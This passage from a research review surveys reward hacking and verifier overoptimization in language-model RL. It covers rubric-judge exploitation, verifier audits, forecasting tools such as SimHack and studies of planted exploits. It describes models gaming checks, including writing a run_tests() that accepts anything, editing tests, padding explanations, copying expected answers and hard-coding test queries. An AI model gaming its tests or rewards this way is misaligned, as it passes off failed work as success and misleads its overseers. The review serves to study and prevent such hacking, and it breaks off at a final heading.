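Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubric by asking the panel to compare the trained policy and the original model, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

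The likely reason is that criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that check correctness or rule something out carried 8.6%. A policy can therefore raise its score by adding material, and it loses little if some of that material is wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, but the reversal is striking because the same judges made both comparisons. A scaling law fitted to a strong panel's rubric scores would not show this loss of quality.

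### Image rewards

There is less evidence from image generation. In *MEND*, Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) trained an open image generator, SD3.5-M, in four runs, each with a different reward. Three of the rewards predict human preferences between images, and the fourth, CLIPScore, measures how well an image matches its prompt. After 100 updates, all four policies scored above the original generator on every evaluator they hadn't been trained on, but in three of the runs some of these scores had already begun to decline.

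A longer run used three rewards and 300 updates. It beat DiffusionNFT, a competing method trained on five rewards, on those three rewards but did worse on three scores it had not trained on. On one of these, HPSv3, it scored 5.87 and DiffusionNFT scored 7.50. This shows a gap between trained and untrained scores, but it does not show that human judgements fell, because the other evaluators are also proxies.

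Saini and colleagues measured how different the images looked from those of the original generator, rather than KL divergence, so their study has no equivalent of OpenAI's coefficients. Their results also show that distance can track optimization poorly. Between updates 25 and 100 of the run trained on PickScore, one of the preference scorers, the policy made a quarter of its total gain on that score but moved 6% of its total distance from the original images.

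### Smooth curves and sudden changes

Smooth curves are useful for forecasting only if stronger optimizers keep behaving in the same way as weaker ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where behaviour changed suddenly as optimizers became stronger, and called these changes "phase transitions". In one simulation of cars merging onto a highway, the true reward depended on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller policies let the controlled car merge, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car stuck. Coste and colleagues summarize the study as finding that lower-capacity policies did not hack these proxies, while higher-capacity ones did. A curve fitted to the smaller policies would not have predicted the change.

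The rubric experiments show no comparable jump. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. At all three sizes, the panel rejected about 39% of new credits at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. The kinds of error also stayed much the same throughout training. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the 4-billion-parameter policy lost the most after its peak in both subjects, so the loss did not grow steadily with size either.

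These results cover a narrow range of behaviour, because the policies could only write text for a judge to read. They could not block a ramp, edit a test or find out how the grader worked. The highway policies failed abruptly once they became capable of a new action that the proxy happened to reward, so smooth results from a setting without such an action are weak evidence about settings that have one.

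### Signals read during a run

If nobody can calculate the peak beforehand, a designer can still watch for it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the "self-internalization gap", which needs neither the panel nor any other judge. At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable those responses are when the policy sees only the prompt:

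$$\text{gap} = \text{average per token of}\;\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's output without the rubric becomes more like its output with the rubric. For example, if the average log probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A later value of −0.1 would mean that the policy depends less on the rubric.

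Within each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The training judge's reward did not help locate that peak, because it kept rising until the end or nearly so. The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since any two quantities that rise through most of a run will correlate strongly. An error of up to 100 steps is also large when HealthBench performance peaks at step 200. Each setting had only one training run.

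The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is given the same rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models may also signal overoptimization. When Coste and colleagues used PPO to optimize the mean of five reward models, the variance between the models almost tripled during training with clean labels. With noisy labels and a penalty for disagreement in the reward, it grew by only about 20%. The team didn't test whether the variance predicts when the gold reward will peak, and the variance wouldn't reveal a mistake that all five models shared.

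These signals can help a designer choose a checkpoint, but they are not forecasts in the sense used here, because a peak is recognizable only after training has passed it. The rubric experiments included one measure available before training, the rate at which each judge agreed with the panel on the original model's responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. GPT-4o-mini, the judge with lower agreement, led to more exploitation, but a comparison of two judges can't establish how much agreement is enough.

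## Auditing automatic verifiers before training

In the rubric experiments, researchers checked how well each judge agreed with a stronger panel on the original model's responses. A designer can test a verifier much more directly by planting a mistake in an output and checking whether the verifier still rewards it. Because the designer planted the mistake, they already know the correct verdict. These tests can include outputs the starting policy would almost never write, since a program, a test suite or a rubric with a judge model will score any output.

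Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and its two tests check that [1, 2, 3] gives 3 and [4, 9] gives 9. A function that returns the last number in the list passes both. Trying this function before training reveals the flaw in the tests. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might reward the wrong function thousands of times. An auditor can probe a rubric in the same way, with a response that repeats a criterion's wording without doing what it asks.

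Probes also reveal the opposite mistake, where the verifier rejects a correct answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested widely used checkers for mathematical answers and found that their reliability varied by 41 points, mostly because of how they handled white space. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing a well-designed check is evidence of an error, while passing only means that none of the checks found one.

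### Selection error, optimism and pessimism

To estimate a verifier's selection error, an auditor takes pairs of outputs with different true rewards and counts how often the verifier scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half an error. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are higher than the true reward on average, and pessimistic if they are lower. Three invented verifiers that score the same two outputs show how these properties differ:

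| | Better output | Worse output | Average gap | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True reward* | *0.9* | *0.5* | | |
| Verifier 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 (optimistic) | 1 |
| Verifier 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.3 (optimistic) | 0.5 |
| Verifier 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 (pessimistic) | 0 |

Verifier 3's scores are the furthest below the truth, but it ranks the outputs perfectly. Since GRPO only compares scores within a group, subtracting 0.3 from every score would not affect training.

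Many verifiers only pass or fail an output. An optimistic error is then a false positive (a wrong output that passes), and a pessimistic error is a false negative (a correct output that fails). If the verifier passes a share $f_+$ of wrong outputs and fails a share $f_-$ of correct ones, then for a randomly drawn correct and wrong output

$$\text{selection error} = \frac{f_+ + f_-}{2}$$

A test suite that accepts 40% of wrong programs and rejects no correct ones has the same selection error, 20%, as one that rejects 40% of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones.

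### An exact reward for explanations

An audit of this kind needs the true reward, so *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where it can be calculated. The task concerns access policies, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains personal data. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all.

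The language model receives a case, the policy and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing those features settles the decision whatever the others are, and it is minimal if no feature can be left out. The exact reward is based on two numbers. Precision $P$ is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall $R$ is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using the reason it covers best. The reward combines them as

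$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and subtracts penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, which gives a true reward of 0.55.

The team then made seven imperfect verifiers, each with one fault:

- The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
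- The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. It gave the explanation with eight features a perfect score.
- The recall-only verifier leaves out precision.
- The noisy verifier misreads each feature as cited or not cited with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
- The coarse verifier can't tell related features apart.
- The stale verifier uses a version of the policy with one rule missing.
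- The judge verifier uses a language model, Claude Haiku, to identify the cited features.

Before training, the team wrote six kinds of explanation for 60 cases: a complete minimal reason, half of that reason, every feature, only the decision, the wrong decision, and only irrelevant features. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually name the same decision. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208, because it can't penalize unnecessary features. Removing the most influential rule from the policy changed 10% of all decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042.

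### Four outcomes of training

The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each verifier for 150 steps and calculated the exact reward of every response alongside the verifier's score. The starting policy had an exact reward of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Two runs trained on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905.

The selection errors below come from a second audit, on the policies used in training. A step has a usable signal if the eight sampled responses don't all get the same score. Where two numbers appear, they come from two random seeds.

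| Verifier | Selection error | Average gap | Steps with a usable signal | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 | Hacked |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 | Hacked |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 | Starved |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.821 | Diluted |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted |
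| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.641 | Diluted |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.844, 0.806 | Harmless |
| Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 | Harmless |
| Judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 | Harmless |

The sufficiency runs are clear cases of overoptimization. In the first, the proxy reward on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy learned to cite more features, about 7.5 per explanation, up from 6.0. Its explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

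With the outcome-only verifier, almost every response named the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update and the true reward ended close to where it began. With noise, the policy still received a signal at every step, but a less reliable one. The harmless verifiers gave inaccurate scores but mostly ranked the explanations correctly.

According to Arunkumar and colleagues, one can predict a run's outcome from the selection error, the sign of the average gap, and how often the reward saturates in a short pilot run. The pilot matters because the sufficiency and outcome-only verifiers are both optimistic and misrank many pairs. Whether a reward saturates depends on what the policy already does well, so auditing the verifier alone can't distinguish a run that will be hacked from one that will lack a training signal.

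They also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \times \text{selection error} \times \text{share of steps with a usable signal}$$

Here $\beta$ is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547$, or 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. But the team ran the second audit after the first set of runs had finished, and took the share of usable steps from the complete runs instead of pilots, so for these runs the formula describes results that were already known.

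The paper's conclusion that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of misranking depends on the last factor in the formula. The two optimistic verifiers, sufficiency and recall-only, have selection errors of about 0.2, as does the 15%-noise verifier. The loss in true reward was between 0.18 and 0.23 for the optimistic verifiers, and 0.19 and 0.22 for the noisy one. The optimistic verifiers therefore did about the same total damage as the noisy one, but in fewer useful steps.

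### The size of the damage did not replicate

The team repeated the experiment with different training software, varying the model, the numerical precision and other settings. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, below the original runs' average of 0.218. The formula's predictions were too high, even though they used the share of usable steps from the run itself. It predicted 0.311 for the first new sufficiency run, where the result was 0.084, and 0.389 for the outcome-only run, where the result was 0.033.

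Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller damage, recording their predictions in advance, but none accounted for it. One related prediction held. A Phi-3.5-mini model showed almost no damage at first (0.017) but lost 0.087 after more initial training, so a policy may need a certain level of competence before it can exploit the verifier.

The difference between optimistic and pessimistic verifiers was clearer here than in the original runs. In the closest match to the original settings, the sufficiency verifier lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093 and the recall-only verifier by 0.122, while 15% noise lowered it by less than 0.02. This supports the advice to prefer a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient. However, a policy that receives little reward can drift in ways the verifier doesn't detect. The outcome-only verifier lowered performance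 by 0.019 with one seed and by 0.094 with another, as much as the sufficiency verifier did.

The evidence comes from models with about 4 billion parameters explaining rule-based decisions. In the audit of 14 real public access policies, the outcome-only verifier again scored close to chance, at 0.488. But the task was so easy that even training on the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the verifiers caused measurable damage. The paper is a preprint, and its replications come from the same team. It shows that a few hundred constructed explanations can reveal a weakness that a model later exploits during training, but it doesn't give a formula that a designer could apply to another task.

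### Error rates and patterns of error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues found that a verifier's overall error rate did not predict the outcome of training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where the true answer is known, and added faults to the answer checker. With a perfect checker, both models improved from about 20% correct to 90%.

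In one experiment, the checker also accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it but still did most of the arithmetic, so accuracy plateaued at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When the checker instead rejected correct answers, this usually only slowed learning. Even when it rejected every answer it identified as English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

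The team explains the difference between the two words by how often the associated behaviour occurs at the start and by its "conditional advantage", which measures whether responses with that behaviour are better or worse than average. Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers to a problem, and the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger word appears in only the two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −1. If it appears in both right answers and one wrong one, it is +1/3. Common triggers tended to cause collapse when this value was negative and a plateau when it was positive.

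Both quantities can be estimated before training, as the team did from 10,240 responses by the starting model. But the calculation requires correct answers, and someone has to know which trigger to look for.

One of Egashira's experiments suggests that selection error does not resolve this negative result, although Arunkumar and colleagues present it as a positive answer. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. The team then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely on one side of the correct value. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers and still accepted every right one, so its selection error was lower by the formula for pass/fail verifiers. Yet training ended worse, probably because the checker now pushed the model consistently in one direction. The sign wouldn't have distinguished the two checkers either, because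 both are optimistic.

Random errors are much less dangerous. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and added fresh random errors to the reward. Average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Plesner and colleagues caution that their results don't establish a general threshold, though later papers often cite the work as showing that training tolerates 15% noise.

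A real verifier usually makes the same mistake each time it sees the same kind of output, so its errors are less likely to average out than independent random errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's errors on different responses to the same prompt.

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied random verifier errors on school mathematics problems and found false negatives more damaging than false positives, according to Arunkumar and colleagues. This result is compatible with the warning about optimistic verifiers, because a policy can't learn to trigger an error that occurs at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, similarly concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

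### Tests that accept wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether an audit could find such errors in a real test suite. The original MBPP tasks have about three tests each, and a later project generated about 105 more per task. Before training, Zhang had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. Zhang then trained the model on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the newer tests in the other.

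The audit predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. This comes close to a true forecast because Zhang preregistered the analysis and repeated it with two other model families. The audit needs a stricter test suite to serve as the gold reward.

However, the errors did surprisingly little harm. After 400 steps, the models trained on the newer tests were only 0.20 percentage points ahead on held-out tasks, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. This is probably because the models didn't learn to exploit the tests. They made the same mistakes before training, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow. This also made the forecast easier, since the audited programs resembled those that training later rewarded. Zhang describes the audit as predicting "exposure, not final damage". The models were also small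 and the runs short.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real software bugs, each with tests that a repair must pass. To find exploitable tests, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong repairs for 49 of these tasks and ran them against the tests. The first version of the paper reported that 28.5% of the 49 tasks accepted a wrong repair. Zhang cites this figure, as do Arunkumar and colleagues. Rajan later compared the repairs with the correct ones and found that, for three of the 14 flagged tasks, the only accepted repair was in fact correct, which lowers the rate to 22.4%.

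The rate also depends on the attacker. When given 30 lines of the correct repair, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an exploit for 28 of the 49 tasks (57.1%) in its first run. Without those lines, its success rate was 32.0%. A low rate from a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence of what a stronger policy could find.

A test can be exploitable without models exploiting it. On DeepSWE 1.1, a newer benchmark, Rajan found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, but confirmed only 12 of 1,344 passing repairs from five leading models as wrong. Other models judged the repairs under strict rules, so the true number may be higher.

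### Tests that reject correct programs

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that some tests in SWE-bench Verified have the opposite fault and reject correct solutions. It found flawed tests of this and other kinds in 59.4% of the tasks it audited. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models solved them inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

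The 59.4% can't be compared directly with Rajan's 22.4%. OpenAI selected tasks that gave models trouble, where unfair tests are more likely, while Rajan looked for tests that were too easy to pass. A test suite can have both faults, for example if it requires a function name that the task never mentions but doesn't check whether the bug is gone. In training, unfair tests withhold reward from good work, and tests that are too easy to pass reward bad work.

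Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can make a test suite reject correct ones. The SWE-ABS paper, which presents a method for strengthening tests, reports that some of its added tests depended on peculiarities of the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks. When Rajan tried to repair tasks, 65 of 105 machine-written tests with a clear result rejected the correct solution. A language model judged 7 of 8 exploitable tasks to be fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. An audit of a test suite therefore has to include unusual correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

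### Bad outputs nobody thought to try

An audit can find only the kinds of bad output that someone thought to include. The sufficiency verifier looked dangerous because Arunkumar and colleagues included explanations that cite every feature. Without these, the verifier's selection error would probably have been much lower, but the policy would still have learned to pad its explanations.

The result of an audit also depends on which outputs it tests. The judge verifier tended to score the team's constructed explanations slightly too low, but it scored the starting policy's own responses too high, averaging 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731. No harm followed in that run, but someone who looked only at the sign of the error would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets.

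Policies also find exploits that nobody planned. Egashira and colleagues expected the checker that rejected English answers to make the models switch languages. The OLMo model instead filled its responses with repeated English words, which the language detector somehow failed to identify as English.

Verifiers can remain exploitable even after extensive repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in an earlier coding benchmark, using automated audits and reviews by engineers. Rajan then attacked 100 of the released tasks and found exploits for 23. One accepted program was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

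*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes to its many software environments during reinforcement learning, even though they had been audited before training. Some of the environments leaked their answers. In one, the agent could find the official bug fix in the project's version history. A test that only submits wrong programs would not reveal this leak, because the program the agent copies is correct.

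*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that, in small simulated tasks, auditing a larger share of the possible hacks lowered the final probability of hacking. In a real task, nobody knows what share an audit covers, because calculating it would require knowing which hacks the audit missed. Training a small policy against the verifier can uncover some of these hacks without anyone having to think of them first, though it may miss hacks that a more capable policy would find.

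## Predicting reward hacking from small reference runs

Small training runs can uncover exploits, and they might also show when an exploit will take over a larger run. The simplest predictor is how often the initial policy uses the exploit, which can be measured without any training. Reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after the policy has produced it, so a common exploit should take over sooner than a rare one.

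### How often the exploit already occurs

Jessica Li tested this in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a study from Prime Intellect, which hosts model training. Li asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for stories about an ancient forest and gave extra reward for one chosen word that the prompt never mentioned. The table shows how long it took until half the stories contained the word.

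| Rewarded word | Initial share of stories | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

If training multiplied the odds of using the word by the same factor at every step, the result for "forgotten" would imply 18.5 steps for "midnight", which is almost exactly right. It would also imply 24 steps for "ocean", 26 for "copper" and 29 for "Tuesday", which are all far too few. With 128 responses per step, "Tuesday" initially appeared about once every five steps, so most early steps had no uses of the word to reinforce.

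Li concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. "Tuesday" did appear in 47.7% of stories by step 100, but its initial rate is uncertain. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would initially have appeared only once.

The same word can also spread at different speeds depending on how the task is scored. In a second experiment, Li rewarded the word "silver" alongside a set of writing rules and kept the prompts fixed while changing how the rules were scored. When the model got credit for the rules only if it satisfied all of them, which it almost never did, half the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it got partial credit for seven rules, so that its score could improve gradually, this took 77 steps. When the task reward is already at its maximum or out of reach, the hidden word is the main source of differences between scores.

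### Adding the grader's acceptance rate

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the initial rate with how often the grader accepts the exploit. Their "exposure" is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f_+$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the exploit's initial rate and $f_+$ is the share that the grader wrongly accepts. Suppose a policy answers 2% of mathematics problems with a lone "{", which the judge accepts 69% of the time, and 1% with only the words "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the exposures are 3.5 and 2.2, so the brace should spread first. An audit of the judge alone would point to the other exploit.

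The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against seven judges and tracked 14 such patterns. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses fell into any of them. To study exploitation, the team planted the patterns in the model's earlier fine-tuning data, because runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Rare exploits may just be slow to appear, as Li argues, but a run can end before they do.

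Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. Ranking patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in six of these runs, and ranking by the initial rate alone did so in two. Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions in advance for ten further runs. They correctly predicted the first exploit in nine, and each time it took hold within the predicted range of steps. These forecasts cover only one small policy and known patterns.

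Exposure did not predict later behavior. In three of the runs with two planted patterns, the second had replaced the first by step 300. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. An accepted exploit there is often the only rewarded response in its group, so GRPO reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. Li saw hacking on very easy tasks too, probably because the hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward. In Lyu's setup, an exploit earns no more than a correct answer.

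Training history can make the initial hacking rate misleading. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* took a coding model that had already learned to hack and trained it on the gold reward for 80 steps, after which its hacking rate fell to 3%. When training switched back to the flawed reward, the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

*SimHack* reports similar counterexamples for onset, the first step at which at least half the sampled outputs hack. Some policies with a higher initial hacking rate reached onset much later. The initial rate also can't explain why onset differs between training recipes for the same policy, since that rate is the same whatever the prompt order, learning rate or number of responses per prompt.

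### Simulating the behaviour instead of the model

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of reward hacking from the whole training recipe. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that a response is correct, hacks the reward, or does something else. At each simulated step, it selects the prompts the recipe would use, samples responses from these probabilities, and updates the probabilities to imitate training.

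The updates apply to log odds. For each prompt, let $\Delta$ be the change since the start in the log odds of a correct response, or of a hack, relative to "something else". Leaving out a term that smooths changes over several steps, the rule is

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \eta\,(A\,\Delta + b)$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate, $A$ strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and $b$ adds new ones. Both $A$ and $b$ depend on the responses just drawn, including responses to other prompts. The simulator learns these effects from reference runs, by choosing the values that make the behaviour recorded at each step as probable as possible.

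In the first update of an invented case with $\eta = 1$, the eight responses to prompt A are two correct programs, one hack and five failures. GRPO gives each of the three rewarded responses an advantage of 1.29, because the hack receives the same reward as a correct program. Averaging over these three responses gives a signal of $2 \times 1.29 / 3 = 0.86$ for correct behaviour and $1 \times 1.29 / 3 = 0.43$ for hacking.

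Suppose the reference runs showed that each unit of hacking signal on A raises the log odds of hacking on prompt B by 2, and each unit of correct signal raises the log odds of a correct program on B by 0.5. The starting $\Delta$ is zero, so only $b$ matters. The log odds on B rise by 0.86 for hacking and 0.43 for correct programs:

| Prompt B | Correct | Hack | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10.0% | 1.0% | 89.0% |
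| After one hack on prompt A | 14.4% | 2.2% | 83.4% |
| If A had produced no hack (two correct, six failures) | 20.9% | 0.9% | 78.2% |

The chance of a hack on B more than doubles, although this step sampled no responses to B. If each response to A has a 5% chance of being a hack, there is about a 66% chance that none of eight responses is a hack, in which case hacking on B becomes slightly less likely. These random differences accumulate over training, so repeated simulations reach onset at different steps, and the forecast is a distribution of onset times.

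### From 0.6 to 4 billion parameters

SimHack collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using 33 recipes and about 9,000 GPU-hours. In the main test, the prompt tells the model that a function called run_tests() will check its solution, but doesn't show that function. The model can exploit this loophole by writing its own version that accepts anything, which the reward counts as a pass.

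The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with one recipe. It then predicted onset for the 4-billion-parameter version under eight recipes, using 100 simulations for each. For comparison, the team split ten real runs of each target recipe in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other.

| Target recipe | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
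|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Same order as the reference runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Prompts most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| *Average* | *11.3%* | *23.5%* |

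SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. Ten runs of a small model thus beat five runs of the actual target, but the baseline is weak because onset varies so much between identical runs. If both halves are equally noisy, even a forecast of the true median would miss by about 17%, so SimHack's 11.3% error probably includes some luck.

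The zeros in the first row probably mean that no run reached onset, because in that case the team recorded the last training step as the onset. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack had almost no advantage in predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking, with a loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the real runs. A cautious designer might care more about predicting this early onset than the median.

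The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model. The team treats sampling from the initial policy as a further one-time use of compute but doesn't report how much it takes. They sampled 1,024 responses for each of 992 prompts, or about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. Fewer might be enough, and the same sample can be reused for every recipe that starts from that policy.

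The most practical test varied the order of the prompts. The team designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four using only the simulator's predictions, and then trained with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms. These predictions came before the runs, but the team doesn't report training with any of the hand-designed orders that the simulator ranked lower. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the human designs.

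### A known exploit on known prompts

SimHack forecasts how fast a policy will adopt a known exploit. A detector must label the exploit in every reference run and in the sample from the initial policy. The prompts must come from the same pool as those in the reference runs, because SimHack learns a separate effect for each prompt and has none for a new one. It can therefore compare training recipes under one flawed reward, but it can't discover an unknown flaw. It wasn't tested on ranking different objectives, which would require reference runs and a detector for each.

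Onset also doesn't measure the loss of true reward, because the detector counts a correct program as a hack if the model also wrote a test function that is too lenient. Some of the outputs labelled as hacks at onset may therefore still solve the problem.

SimHack also can't distinguish between degrees of rarity when an exploit never appears in the initial sample. It assigns the exploit a small positive probability, whether the real rate is one in ten thousand or one in a billion. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such rates in a 20-billion-parameter model using importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a few words that made an exploit more likely, counted the resulting exploits, and corrected for how improbable those words were.

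Importance sampling greatly underestimated the exploit rate early in training. At the first checkpoint, it gave a rate of 0.0000003%, while ordinary sampling gave 0.029%. Most early exploits followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the added words led the model away from the reasoning that usually preceded exploits. Still, the trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints separated exploits that later became common from those that didn't. However, the experiment used fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI concedes that telling this model apart from controls was probably too easy.

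### Planted and natural exploits

SimHack's evidence comes from loopholes that researchers built. A planted loophole can still resemble natural ones if models find it unaided. *Steering RL Training*, which uses the same kind of test-overwriting loophole, required models to discover the exploit without prompts or training about hacking.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a setting where the true reward is easy to calculate. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also cheat by editing the problem or the test. Only two of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated, although nobody had asked o4-mini to do so. All started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero,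 but two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters later peaked at 80 to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

The trained models also cheated on other tasks, but not with the same exploit. On Countdown, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model learned to make the test accept everything. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, models trained this way instead copied expected answers from the visible tests. A monitor model flagged 3% of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions as cheating before any of this training and 38% after it. A planted exploit may therefore show that training encourages cheating in general, but not what form the cheating will take on other tasks.

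*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) tested how consistent the tendency to reward hack is in finished models. It gave 12 models 21 text games and a simulated file system with planted shortcuts, such as a file containing the solution or source code with an exploitable bug, so that a program could record every use of a shortcut without a judge. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file in 7% and exploited bugs in 8%. Across the 12 models, the published rates for these two shortcuts have a correlation of about 0.01, so how often a model uses one is practically no help in predicting how often it will use the other.

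The count is ambiguous, because the instructions didn't forbid reading other files and a model may have opened one just to explore. Still, most of the models that Roth and colleagues examined more closely hacked more often as the games got harder, which agrees with Lyu and Li's results on hard tasks. So we may learn more from planted exploits about the conditions that favour hacking than about how often a natural exploit will occur.

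### When the small model behaves differently

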